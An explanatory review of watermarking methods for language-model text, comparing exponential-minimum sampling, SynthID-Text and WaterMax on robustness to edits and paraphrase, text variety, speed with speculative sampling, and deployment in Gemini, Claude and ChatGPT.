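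Kodama and colleagues nevertheless report nearly identical p-values for SimKey and an ordinary hash on unedited text. This would make sense if the ordinary hash also chose among four keys, but they don't specify whether it did.

Four bits and four index numbers allow at most 64 keys for any secret value. Kodama and colleagues treat the costs as independent, but with so few keys a common word will often recur under the same key and get the same cost. Scoring each token-key pair only once would solve this, as it does for repeated phrases.

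They compared SimKey with an ordinary hash of eight tokens for all three families. In the replacement tests, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote the texts, and a program replaced 15 or 30 tokens with either random tokens from the vocabulary (unrelated) or plausible substitutes chosen by the language model BERT (related). In the translation test, a program translated whole texts into French and back. Each cell gives the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, first with the ordinary hash and then with SimKey.

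| Edit | Exponential-minimum | SynthID-Text | WaterMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 related tokens | 0.025 → 0.450 | 0.500 → 0.875 | 0.025 → 0.613 |
| 30 related tokens | 0.063 → 0.325 | 0.288 → 0.800 | 0.013 → 0.375 |
| 15 unrelated tokens | 0.063 → 0.075 | 0.813 → 0.700 | 0.075 → 0.250 |
| 30 unrelated tokens | 0.013 → 0.038 | 0.225 → 0.138 | 0.013 → 0.050 |
| French and back | 0.113 → 0.500 | 0.625 → 0.688 | 0.013 → 0.300 |

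SimKey helps all three families when the replacements fit the context. Kodama and colleagues don't want it to help when the replacements don't fit, because someone could then add unrelated and perhaps harmful text to a watermarked passage and pass it off as the model's. The results mostly agree with this aim, but after 15 random replacements WaterMax keeps more of its watermark with SimKey than with the hash. Random tokens are also a crude substitute for the case that matters, a fluent harmful paragraph on another subject.

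The samples are small. The translation test used 80 watermarked and 120 unwatermarked texts, and all the other rates are also multiples of 1/80. For SynthID-Text, the rise under translation from 0.625 to 0.688 is five more texts, which could easily be chance. The rises for exponential-minimum sampling (31 texts) and WaterMax (23 texts) are too large to be easily explained by chance. The threshold is also rough, since 1% of 120 unwatermarked texts is about one text.

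One comparison in the table suggests other uncontrolled differences. An ordinary hash treats related and unrelated replacements the same way, so with that hash both kinds should reduce detection equally. But with 15 replacements, the detector identified 65 SynthID-Text passages after unrelated edits and only 40 after related ones.

In another test, Kodama and colleagues translated individual tokens into French and back in texts from the smaller Llama-3-8B. SimKey clearly raised the true positive rate for exponential-minimum sampling and WaterMax. It improved the rate little for SynthID-Text, but lowered the median p-value by several orders of magnitude.

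### Why does SynthID-Text start so far ahead?

With the ordinary hash, SynthID-Text had a true positive rate of 0.625 after translation, compared with 0.113 for exponential-minimum sampling and 0.013 for WaterMax. Kodama and colleagues don't explain the difference. All three methods used the same eight-token window, so the hash itself should have reduced their detection rates about equally.

Low entropy is one likely reason. When a large instruction-tuned model is sampled with top-p at 0.9, the next token is often nearly certain. Kodama and colleagues score exponential-minimum sampling with −log u, which gives a reading of only 0.95 per 100 tokens at the nearly certain step from the earlier sections. Thirty tournament layers would give about 2.0 if each lost about 2% of its signal, so the tournament would have more evidence to lose.

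The tournament may also have been stronger than the standard version, which has two competitors per match. Kodama and colleagues measured higher perplexity for SynthID-Text than for exponential-minimum sampling, and the standard version should not cause this difference on average.

A test on different text suggests that the tournament does not always lead. In *MirrorMark*, Jiang, Kordi Boroujeny and colleagues (2026) had LLaMA-2-7B write 400-token continuations of news articles at temperature 1, where the model has much more choice, and then paraphrased them with the model Pegasus. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught 28.0% of the paraphrased texts from exponential-minimum sampling and 26.3% of those from the tournament.

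### SynthID-Text after paraphrasing

Sun and colleagues tested SynthID-Text more widely when they compared it with HammingMark, their sentence-level watermark. Two models wrote 200-token texts from 500 web pages and 500 book passages. Three paraphrasing models (Parrot, Pegasus and Dipper) and the large language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro then rewrote the texts. The table gives the true positive rate of SynthID-Text at a 1% false positive rate.

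| Model and text | Unedited | Parrot | Pegasus | Dipper | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, web | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Mistral-7B, books | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, books | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

A detector could reach a rate of 0.01 by flagging texts at random, so paraphrasing left almost nothing to detect in Qwen's texts. This loss could not be predicted from the rates on unedited texts, which are nearly the same for both models because a text that barely crosses the threshold counts the same as one that crosses it by a wide margin. Mistral's unedited texts probably crossed it by a wider margin than Qwen's.

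The green list shows the same pattern, with rates between 0.31 and 0.59 on Mistral's web texts and between 0.02 and 0.08 on Qwen's. The weakness therefore affects word-level watermarks in general, not just the tournament. Because HammingMark tests the meaning of sentences, its better detector still caught 89% to 97% of the rewritten web texts. But Sun and colleagues ran the rival methods at default settings, so tuning them might narrow the gap.

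### Reading a message by the same search

A detector that can find the best-fitting key can also read a message, such as the model's version or the time of writing. In the simplest scheme, each possible message has its own key. The generator uses the key for the chosen message, and the detector computes the total cost under every key and selects the message whose key gives the lowest total.

This is a search over whole texts, so it needs little evidence. A 36-bit message has about 69 billion possible values. Multiplying the weather example's p-value for 100 tokens by that number gives about 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is still strong evidence. The obstacle is computing 69 billion totals.

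MirrorMark splits the message into short symbols and assigns each token to one of them. With two bits per symbol, a 36-bit message has 18 symbols with four possible values each, so the detector needs only 72 totals. But it has to recover each symbol from only the tokens assigned to it, about 22 out of 400.

Jiang and colleagues also make wrong values easier to rule out by using the keyed numbers u to send a 1 and the mirrored numbers 1 − u to send a 0. The detector scores each token by the negative natural log of its number, so a lower score is a better match. If "gloomy" has a keyed number of 0.90, its score is 0.105 when the detector tries a 1 and 2.30 when it tries a 0. With separate keys, the wrong value would average 1 per token. In the weather example, mirroring raises that average to 1.89, while the right value still averages 0.365. For symbols with more than two values, the method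 reflects the numbers around evenly spaced points. With m bits, the value M turns u into M/2^m − u, plus 1 if the result is negative. All these numbers are still uniform, so the sampler remains distortion-free.

*WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to tournaments. A token with a g-value of 1 when the message bit is 0 has a g-value of 0 when the bit is 1. In one layer of the weather example, the mean g-value is 0.659 under the right bit and 0.341 under the wrong one. In the standard setting, each token carries two message bits, and the sampler also suppresses words that the wrong bits would favour, which changes the model's probabilities. On 256-token texts from Llama-3-8B, the detector read 99.0% of the bits correctly for a 16-bit message and 91.6% for a 48-bit message, which leaves fewer tokens for each bit.

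Editing makes the message harder to read correctly before it makes the watermark harder to detect. Jiang and colleagues mixed unwatermarked text into 400-token texts that carried 36 bits, keeping the length the same, and also paraphrased such texts with Pegasus. The table gives the share of message bits read correctly (guessing would give 50%) and the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. The tournament figures are for the Bayesian score.

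| Edit | Exponential-minimum, bits | Exponential-minimum, TPR | Tournament, bits | Tournament, TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 100% | 96.8% | 100% |
| 20% other text | 96.9% | 100% | 91.1% | 98.4% |
| 40% other text | 93.3% | 100% | 83.2% | 92.2% |
| Paraphrase | 54.3% | 57.8% | 52.2% | 22.2% |

Even at 98.9% bit accuracy, only about two thirds of the unedited texts would yield all 36 bits correctly if errors were independent, so a practical system would need error correction.

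After paraphrasing, exponential-minimum sampling had a detection rate of 28.0% without a message and a higher rate with one, even though the extra search should have lowered it. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gain to the mirrored numbers, which they think keep the best total for watermarked text further from the best total for unrelated text. The message itself was almost entirely lost. Detection needs only a low total over the whole text, but reading the message requires the right value to have a better total than every other value in each of the 18 symbols. A paraphrase leaves too few original words in each symbol to identify the right value.

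## What do the three methods do to the quality and variety of text?

All three methods can leave the average quality of a single answer almost unchanged, but they have a clearer effect on variety. When many people ask the same question under one key, the answers resemble one another more than the model's ordinary answers would. A method can reduce variety in this way and still be distortion-free, because the term covers guarantees of very different strength.

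### One token, one response, many responses

Dathathri and colleagues call the weakest guarantee single-token non-distortion. Exponential-minimum sampling and the two-competitor tournament both meet it. This guarantee depends only on the sampling rule, so it holds even if the key module repeatedly supplies the same seed.

Single-sequence non-distortion covers a whole response. For every prompt x and response y, the probability of y, averaged over random keys k, has to equal the model's own:

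E[P(y | x, k)] = p(y | x).

The strongest version covers several responses together. Huang and Wan require it of any watermark they call imperceptible, because someone who can query a model repeatedly might otherwise notice the pattern. For N prompts and responses, the condition is

E[P(y₁ | x₁, k) × … × P(y_N | x_N, k)] = p(y₁ | x₁) × … × p(y_N | x_N),

where k now stands for all the keys used in the series.

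Suppose the model reaches "The weather today is cold and" twice, with the same probabilities each time, including 0.50 for "grey". Ordinary sampling produces "grey" both times with probability 0.25. Exponential-minimum sampling with a repeated seed does so with probability 0.50, because it always produces the same word both times. Each choice on its own still gives "grey" half the time, so the single-token condition holds. The single-sequence condition fails if both choices are in one response, but if they are in separate responses, only the strongest condition fails.

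Feng and colleagues note that a distortion-free watermark preserves a model's expected performance on later tasks only if the seeds do not repeat. Repeated seeds therefore also weaken the usual argument that such a watermark cannot harm the model's usefulness.

### Skipping contexts that recur

Repeated context masking prevents the program from using the same seed twice. The program lists the contexts that have already supplied a seed and makes an ordinary random draw whenever one recurs. The list covers the last K responses, including the current one, so with K = 1 the program clears it after each response. An operator could also keep the list forever. Dathathri and colleagues prove that a list covering K responses gives non-distortion for K responses.

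With K = 1, little evidence is lost, because the detector can find most of the repeated contexts in the text itself and skip them, as it should anyway to keep its p-values valid. A longer history loses more evidence, because the detector doesn't have the other responses and can't identify which tokens came from ordinary draws. If 30% of the tokens came from ordinary draws, the average gap would fall to 70% of its usual size, and detection would take about twice as many tokens. An unlimited history would gradually remove the watermark from every common phrase. Dathathri and colleagues use K = 1 for most of their experiments and accept some loss of variety between responses.

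Masking also matters because a real operator uses one key, while the proofs average over all keys. Sander and colleagues tested their watermark, TextSeal, on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. In one comparison it lowered accuracy from 97.0% to 93.3%, mostly because the model left out an import line. When they repeated the test with five keys, accuracy averaged 97.6% with the watermark and 97.1% without, so the first result probably reflects an unlucky key. Masking reduced the standard deviation across keys from 2.4 percentage points to 0.7 on HumanEval, and from 1.6 to 0.6 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Five keys give only a rough estimate of spread, and on a third benchmark the spread rose slightly, but the two large reductions are what we would expect if repeated seeds make a model's behaviour depend on its key.

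### Identical answers and loops

With a context hash, the key and prompt fully determine the output of exponential-minimum sampling, so a user who asks for a second answer to the same prompt gets identical text.

The same property can trap the model in a loop. When a phrase as long as the hash window recurs within a response, the keyed numbers recur too. If the probabilities have changed little, the same token wins again. That token completes another repeated context, which can repeat the next token too. The loop ends when the probabilities shift enough to change the winner. In the earlier example, "gloomy" beat "overcast" by 0.70 to 0.74, so lowering the probability of "gloomy" from 0.15 to 0.14 would be enough. But language models often assign more probability to a phrase they have already written, which keeps the loop going.

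Sander and colleagues saw the effect in the mathematical solutions mentioned earlier. The model wrote 5,000 solutions with each method at temperature 1, using a three-token window. The team discarded solutions that were unfinished or wrong, or that repeated a 100-character passage at least three times. Without a watermark, 48.0% of the solutions passed, compared with 48.2% for a ten-layer tournament and 39.8% for exponential-minimum sampling. Exponential-minimum sampling thus produced about 400 fewer passing solutions than the model did without a watermark, a difference far too large to be chance. Its passing solutions were also shorter, at about 2,400 tokens against 3,300 to 3,500 for the other methods, because the filter had removed the long repetitive ones. Sander and colleagues leave masking out of their main experiments because, they say, contexts of three or more tokens rarely repeat.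 The discarded solutions suggest that such contexts repeat more often over thousands of tokens, though the claim may hold for short answers.

A tournament keeps some randomness because the program still makes a random draw after the last layer. Each layer concentrates the distribution, so more layers leave less randomness. The table below gives the chance that two answers get the same next word at a step like the one in the weather example, if they share a key and have been identical so far. It also gives the average number of such steps until the answers differ. The rows for ten and thirty layers assume that the chance of a difference shrinks by 7% to 9% per layer, close to the rate over the first few layers.

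| Method | Same word | Steps until a difference |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 36.5% | 1.6 |
| Tournament, one layer | 41% | 1.7 |
| Tournament, ten layers | 69–75% | 3–4 |
| Tournament, thirty layers | 93–96% | 14–27 |
| Exponential-minimum, one key | 100% | never |
| Exponential-minimum, two keys (10% second key) | 89% | 9 |
| Exponential-minimum, two keys (50% second key) | 68% | 3 |

With the usual thirty layers, a tournament is nearly deterministic at any one step. This matters less over a whole answer, because once two answers differ by a word, their contexts and seeds differ too, and they usually diverge. A user would notice the similarity in the openings. Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text and exponential-minimum sampling both reduce variety between responses, but SynthID-Text reduces it less at the same detection rate.

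WaterMax draws fresh drafts each time, so it isn't deterministic either. But under a fixed key, the same texts score high every time. If all eight drafts differ and have independent scores, a text near the top of the score range becomes almost eight times as likely as it would be without the watermark, and a text with a median score becomes one-sixteenth as likely. The chance that two users receive the same passage rises by a factor of 64/15, or about 4.3, though for a long passage this chance is tiny to begin with. Huang and Wan nevertheless object that WaterMax alters the distribution significantly over several responses, even though it preserves it for a single one.

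### How much variety is lost?

Huang and Wan also measured variety in their WaterPool experiments, in which OPT-1.3B wrote 20 answers to each prompt. They calculated the percentage of word pairs and triples in the answers that were distinct. Their version of exponential-minimum sampling draws its key from a limited pool, so it can give more than one answer to a prompt. The "fresh keys" rows use WaterPool, which gives every response a new random key. The figures are for open-ended text.

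| Method | Distinct pairs, all answers | Distinct triples, same prompt | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 38.8 | 96.2 | 7.8 |
| Exponential-minimum, limited pool | 30.2 | 82.2 | 7.8 |
| Exponential-minimum, fresh keys | 38.7 | 96.2 | 7.8 |
| Inverse transform, limited pool | 34.4 | 83.7 | 7.5 |
| Inverse transform, fresh keys | 38.8 | 96.2 | 7.8 |
| Green list, context hash | 36.7 | 95.9 | 9.6 |

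Both exponential-minimum rows use the same sampling rule, so the limited pool must account for the loss. For answers to the same prompt, the drop from 96.2 to 82.2 is about what three exact copies in every twenty answers would cause. In answers to factual questions, distinct pairs also fell, from 31.5 to 22.6, and returned to 31.5 with fresh keys.

The main drawback of exponential-minimum sampling was a loss of variety, which a comparison based on perplexity alone would have missed. The green list raised perplexity considerably but reduced variety only a little.

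### Alternating between two keys

Sander and colleagues designed TextSeal, published in May 2026, to restore some variety without storing a key for every response. At each step, the program chooses one of two secret keys at random, using the second with probability α (0.1 by default and at most 0.5), and then applies exponential-minimum sampling. The choice of key doesn't depend on the token, so the method still satisfies the single-token condition.

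The detector has no record of which key produced which token. It computes the cost under both and adds them with weights 1 − α and α. Let

θ = (1 − α)² + α².

Compared with a single known key, the average gap between watermarked and unrelated text is multiplied by θ, and the standard deviation in unrelated text by √θ. The ratio of the gap to the standard deviation is therefore also multiplied by √θ, so detection takes 1/θ times as many tokens. The default α gives θ = 0.82 and requires about 22% more tokens, while α = 0.5 requires twice as many.

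θ is also the chance that two answers use the same key at a given step. When they do, and the context is the same, they write the same word. When they don't, they agree only as often as two ordinary draws would. Variety and detection therefore trade off directly through one number, and the default setting gives up little of either.

The second key also helps avoid loops. If the program masks contexts, it can use one key the first time a context appears and the other the second time, so it needs an ordinary draw only from the third time on. In the test on mathematical solutions, 47.0% of TextSeal's solutions passed the filter even without masking, close to the 48.0% without a watermark.

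Sander and colleagues compared this remedy with others by generating two answers per prompt and measuring their overlap. Turning the watermark off at random for some tokens also restores variety, but those tokens contribute nothing to detection. Turning it off only when the winning token has a low keyed number loses less evidence but distorts the probabilities. With a cut-off of 0.5, for example, two tokens with probabilities 0.90 and 0.10 would appear with probabilities 0.858 and 0.142. A corrected version, whose cut-off depends on the token's probability, removes this distortion. It did slightly better than two keys where detection was strongest, and about as well elsewhere.

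In the reported comparison, which varied α in TextSeal and the number of layers in SynthID-Text, TextSeal gives stronger detection at every level of variety. But TextSeal's detector weighted tokens by entropy and SynthID-Text's did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of TextSeal's second key.

### What readers notice

The largest test with people took place in Google's Gemini chatbot. Dathathri and colleagues sent a random share of queries to a model with the non-distortionary version of SynthID-Text and an equal number to the same model without it. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both rates are shares of all the thumbs that users gave, so they amount to a single result.

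The test shows that the watermark did not make ordinary chatbot answers noticeably worse on average. The test's precision depends on the number of ratings, which is smaller than the number of responses. If users rated one response in a hundred, each version would have about 100,000 ratings, and the test could easily miss a real change of 0.3 percentage points. An average over all queries could also hide worse answers on a rare kind of task.

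In a smaller controlled test, raters compared watermarked and ordinary answers from Gemma 7B-IT to 3,000 questions. They showed no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. But a test can miss a difference if it is too small, so this result alone doesn't establish that the answers were equally good.

Sander and colleagues addressed that weakness with an equivalence test, which assumes that a meaningful difference exists unless the data rule it out. They collected 6,000 pairs of answers in five languages from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and three people judged each pair. The majority preferred the watermarked answer in 643 pairs and the ordinary one in 620. The rest were ties. Overall, the data ruled out a difference of five percentage points or more in either direction, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.6 to +1.4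 points. Four of the languages also passed the test when analysed separately, and Arabic narrowly failed.

The instructions asked for answers of 50 to 150 words, which leaves little room for loops. More importantly, none of these tests can detect a loss of variety, because nobody saw several answers to the same question from the same model. Such a loss doesn't affect a person who asks once, but it may matter a good deal to someone who asks for ten story ideas in ten separate requests, or has a program choose the best of many attempts. Sander and colleagues acknowledge this loss and suggest that it may be small for modern reasoning models, whose answers already vary little. Nobody has yet measured it across model families.

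### Why did perplexity rise in the SimKey experiments?

Kodama and colleagues found that text from exponential-minimum sampling had nearly the same perplexity as unwatermarked text. SynthID-Text had a moderately higher perplexity and WaterMax had the highest. These results seem to conflict with those of Dathathri and colleagues, who found no significant change for non-distortionary SynthID-Text, and those of Giboulot and Furon, who report a negligible loss for WaterMax.

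If a watermark preserves the distribution of whole responses, it can't change their average perplexity over random keys, whichever model computes it. A real increase therefore means that the set-up didn't preserve that distribution.

Duplicate drafts are a strong candidate explanation for WaterMax's higher perplexity. Kodama and colleagues' settings probably left the model little choice at many steps, which makes identical drafts common, and selection then picks rarer alternatives more often than the model would. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, choosing among eight one-token drafts raises the rare token's share to 0.285 and the perplexity from 1.38 to 2.08. Longer drafts would reduce this effect. Beam search at the start of each chunk could also raise perplexity by selecting unlikely words. Kodama and colleagues do not report the number or length of their drafts,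 or whether they used beam search, so we can't tell from their paper how much either contributed.

Duplicates could explain the result for SynthID-Text too, but only if matches had more than two competitors. The paper doesn't give the number of competitors or layers. The order of operations could also explain the result. Dathathri and colleagues remove unlikely tokens before running the tournament. If a program runs thirty layers first, one token ends up with almost all the probability, so the later step has little left to remove. In the weather example, "cloudy" would then appear about 5% of the time instead of never. But the same mistake would raise the perplexity of exponential-minimum sampling, and Kodama and colleagues saw almost no increase there.

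Kodama and colleagues measured perplexity with both the new key module, SimKey, and an ordinary hash, and the three methods ranked in the same order. This makes sampling noise less likely to explain the whole ranking, and SimKey an unlikely cause. They don't say how many texts they measured, though, so the moderate increase for SynthID-Text is harder to judge than the larger one for WaterMax.

Perplexity is also lower for repetitive text, so loops could make exponential-minimum sampling look better than it is. In Huang and Wan's test, inverse transform sampling lowered perplexity from 7.8 to 7.5 while making the answers less varied. But loops cannot explain why the other two methods had higher perplexity than unwatermarked text. Kodama and colleagues have published their code, so rerunning it with two competitors per match and masking within each response could show whether the increase for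 SynthID-Text comes from the method or its settings.

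## Can these methods run inside a commercial chatbot?

Exponential-minimum sampling and tournament sampling need little enough computation to run in a commercial chatbot, and Google and Anthropic already use tournament sampling. WaterMax needs many times as much computation because the model has to write multiple drafts. A harder engineering problem is combining a keyed choice with speculative sampling, a common way to speed up large models.

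### Time and computing power

Dathathri and colleagues timed Gemma 7B-IT on four of Google's AI chips. The model took 15.527 milliseconds per token without a watermark and 15.615 with a thirty-layer tournament, an increase of 0.57%. Exponential-minimum sampling added 0.26% and the green list 0.28%. For a 500-token answer, which takes nearly eight seconds, the tournament adds less than 0.05 seconds.

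Watermarking adds work only after the model has computed its probabilities, so the added time doesn't grow with the model's size. Sander and colleagues measured this on Qwen models of different sizes, using one H200 graphics processor. A ten-layer tournament added about 0.24 milliseconds per token to each, an increase of 1.1% for the 0.8-billion-parameter model and 0.4% for the 27-billion-parameter one. Their own method, TextSeal, computes keyed numbers only for the tokens that remain after top-p filtering, usually about 200, and added about 0.07 milliseconds per token.

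Such small figures depend on efficient code. *Improving the Trade-off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 29.2 milliseconds per token for Gemma 7B with exponential-minimum sampling and 41.3 with a thirty-layer tournament. In Google's test, the two methods differed by about 0.05 milliseconds.

With ten drafts, WaterMax generates ten times as many tokens, though it can generate the drafts of a chunk in parallel. A processor serving a single user spends much of its time loading the model's weights from memory, so it can generate ten drafts in little more time than one. But a busy service already uses that spare capacity for other customers, so ten drafts use as much capacity as ten requests. Sander and colleagues call WaterMax impractical for production because it needs several generations per query. The delay for the reader is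 less of a problem, since with 16-token chunks and parallel drafts at Gemma's speed, the first words would appear after about a quarter of a second.

Detection takes little compute for all three families. The detector needs only the text, the key and the model's tokenizer, which lets it split the text exactly as the model did. At the speeds Sander and colleagues measured, their plain detector would check 1,000 tokens in about 7 milliseconds, while the 27-billion-parameter model would take about a minute to write them.

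### How speculative sampling interferes with a keyed choice

In speculative sampling, a small model proposes the next few tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. This saves time because checking several tokens takes the large model little longer than generating one. The rule for accepting or rejecting the proposed tokens ensures that the output has the large model's distribution.

Suppose the large model gives the usual probabilities after "The weather today is cold and", while a small model gives "grey" too high a probability. Let P be the large model's probability for a proposed word and Q the small model's. The program always accepts the word if P is at least as large as Q, and otherwise accepts it with probability P/Q.

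| Word | Large model (P) | Small model (Q) | Chance of acceptance | Shortfall (P − Q, if positive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.50 | 0.70 | 71% | 0 |
| overcast | 0.30 | 0.20 | 100% | 0.10 |
| gloomy | 0.15 | 0.05 | 100% | 0.10 |
| cloudy | 0.05 | 0.05 | 100% | 0 |

The program accepts 80% of proposals. After a rejection it draws a replacement in proportion to the shortfalls, so "overcast" and "gloomy" are equally likely. "Overcast" therefore appears with its original probability, 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30, and the other three words also keep their original probabilities.

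A watermark needs a strong link between the keyed numbers and the chosen word. In speculative sampling, a word can come from the small model's distribution or the replacement distribution, depending on a random draw that the detector can't reconstruct. Dathathri and colleagues offer two methods, one that preserves detection and one that preserves speed.

The high-detectability version keeps the watermark at full strength but may accept fewer proposals. Its output has to follow the large model's watermarked distribution exactly. The natural way to do this is to give both models the same keyed numbers and apply the accept-or-reject rule to their watermarked distributions. With exponential-minimum sampling, each model then has only one possible choice, and a proposal is accepted only if the two choices match. In the weather example this happens 78% of the time, slightly less than the usual 80%.

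The loss can be larger. Suppose each model chooses among ten equally likely words, eight of which are the same for both models. Ordinary speculative sampling would again accept 80% of proposals. With shared keyed numbers, the models choose the same word only if the highest number among all twelve words belongs to one of the eight they share, which happens 67% of the time. If the small model proposes four tokens at a time, this lowers the average from about 3.4 tokens per step to 2.6.

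Dathathri and colleagues' fast version keeps the acceptance rate at 80%. The small model makes a keyed choice from its own distribution. The program then uses an ordinary random number to accept or reject that choice, and a second set of keyed numbers to select any replacement. Averaged over keys, the small model still proposes each token with its original probability, so the acceptance rate doesn't change. This works only if the watermark is distortion-free for single tokens. In a test with Gemma 7B-IT as the large model and Gemma 2B-IT proposing three tokens at a time, acceptance rates were very similar with and without the watermark.

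The fast version weakens detection because the detector doesn't know which set of keyed numbers produced each token. It has to combine the two scores, as TextSeal's detector does for its two keys. If 80% of tokens come from the first set, and both sets leave equally strong evidence, the formula for two keys implies that detection takes about 47% more tokens than if each token's source were known. Dathathri and colleagues developed a version of their Bayesian score to recover some of the loss, and recommend the fast method where speed matters most.

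Sander and colleagues use the same arrangement for multi-token prediction, in which extra output layers of the large model replace the separate small model. TextSeal's first key marks accepted guesses and its second marks replacements. Acceptance rates stayed between 29% and 46%, with or without the watermark. With the keys mixed in those proportions, detection takes 1.7 to 2 times as many tokens as with one known key, but 400-token answers still gave p-values well below 0.01.

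### Adding the acceptance decision to the key

In 2024 Hu and Huang proved that no method can always keep both the full watermark and the highest acceptance rate. He and colleagues, writing in February 2026, found a way around this result. Hu and Huang had counted a watermark as preserved only if the output matched one particular watermarked distribution. He and colleagues instead measure how much of the model's choice the keyed numbers determine:

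strength = entropy of P − average entropy that remains once the keyed numbers are known.

The maximum strength is the entropy of P, which a watermark reaches when the keyed numbers fully determine each token. Exponential-minimum sampling reaches it, and tournament sampling approaches it as the number of layers grows. For the best possible test, the p-value after n tokens shrinks roughly like e^(−n × strength). Practical detectors don't reach this rate because the test needs the model's exact probabilities.

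The weather example has a maximum strength of 1.14, using natural logarithms. In the fast version, the keyed numbers don't fully determine the next token when the small model proposes "grey", because the random draw accepts it only 71% of the time. This lowers the strength to 0.72, so the best possible test needs about 58% more tokens.

He and colleagues remove the doubt by computing the acceptance number from the key as well. If this number is below 0.714, the program accepts "grey"; otherwise it uses the keyed replacement. Every step is now a fixed function of the key, the context and the two models' probabilities. They prove that, with exponential-minimum sampling, this method preserves each token's average distribution, the highest possible acceptance rate and the maximum watermark strength.

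The detector can recompute the acceptance number but not the cut-off of 0.714, which depends on the two models' probabilities. A low number still suggests that the proposed token was accepted, and a high number suggests that it was replaced. For exponential-minimum sampling, He and colleagues try 100 cut-offs on training texts and choose one to use for all tokens. For the tournament, they train a small neural network to estimate a cut-off for each token from its 60 g-values, 30 from each set.

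The simpler detector has the advantage that the usual p-value formula still applies. It chooses between the two keyed numbers using only the acceptance number, which is independent of both, so the selected number is still uniform in unrelated text. The network's choice depends on the g-values themselves, so it can't use that formula. He and colleagues used 1,000 human-written texts to train the tournament detector and another 1,000 to test it.

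The method was tested on two pairs of models answering questions. In the first, Gemma 2B proposed tokens for Gemma 7B, four at a time, and the pair averaged 3.292 tokens per step with either exponential-minimum or tournament sampling and 3.293 without a watermark. In the second, a 68-million-parameter Llama model proposed tokens for a 7-billion-parameter one, and the pair averaged 2.10 tokens per step with exponential-minimum sampling, 2.09 with tournament sampling and 2.10 without a watermark.

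At a false positive rate of 1%, the new detectors also caught more watermarked texts of the same length than the earlier combined scores did. By 200 tokens, they came close to an ideal detector that is always told which keyed numbers to use. He and colleagues did not test edited texts.

When the large model accepts every proposal, it adds one more token of its own, and the acceptance number gives no information about that token. He and colleagues simplify by treating these extra tokens as negligible, which looks doubtful for the Gemma pair. If every proposal had the same chance of acceptance, that pair's average of 3.292 tokens per step would mean that the extra tokens make up about 12% of the text. For the Llama pair, the figure would be about 4%.

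The measured speeds were less impressive than the acceptance rates. The table gives milliseconds per token for Gemma 7B.

| Tokens proposed at a time | No watermark | Exponential-minimum | Thirty-layer tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary generation) | not reported | 29.2 | 41.3 |
| 2 | 22.7 | 26.0 | 38.1 |
| 3 | 23.8 | 26.8 | 35.6 |
| 4 | 26.1 | 28.9 | 41.1 |

With four proposals, speculative sampling saved almost no time for either watermark. He et al. suggest that computing the watermark, checking tokens and switching between models may take up the time it would otherwise save. A company with faster code could save more time.

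WaterMax needs no special version of speculative sampling, because each of its drafts is ordinary model output. But speculative sampling and generating drafts in parallel both use the processor's spare capacity, so an operator who combines them can't expect the full benefit of each.

### Use in Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT

Google began watermarking responses in Gemini and Gemini Advanced with SynthID-Text in 2024, after a live test with users. Dathathri and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, this was the first large-scale deployment of a watermark of this kind.

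Other companies followed because Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated content in a machine-readable way. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026 and, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, exempts very short text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that providers had until 2 December to make older models comply.

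The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out how companies can comply. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission says the code gives signatories a predictable way to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft have agreed to it.

On 14 August Anthropic announced that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text. It applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it by region. Anthropic said that the key and a few preceding words determine each choice, and that the watermark contains nothing about the user, their organisation or their chats. It also said the signal is weak in short passages, factual statements and code, although comments within code leave more room for it. According to Anthropic, the watermark barely affects speed and uses no extra tokens, so the price stays the same.

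Anthropic did not disclose the number of tournament layers, the exact context length, the detector's scoring method or its error rates. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how long a text has to be for reliable detection, or how often the detector flags text written without Claude. The announcement doesn't mention speculative sampling either.

By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, including older ones like Claude Opus 3, Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The watermark also covers Claude's output through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. In six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable when a customer changes temperature, top-p or top-k from the default. The published tournament method works at any temperature above zero and with any top-k of at least two, so the problem more likely comes from how Anthropic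 added the watermark to those models than from the method itself.

The detection tool that Anthropic promised in August is in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply for access, as can some businesses that need to check their own Claude output. Anthropic plans to widen access over time. Its public page, *Check if content is made with Claude*, accepts files such as images and videos but does not test pasted text. Most people therefore still can't check a text for Claude's watermark (Stellman, 2026, *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*).

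OpenAI took a narrower approach in October, when it announced a text watermark for EU users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Bonk (2026), in *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*, attributes the move to the new transparency rules. The watermark is called textGrain, and business customers who use OpenAI's models through its API can switch it on anywhere in the world, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*.

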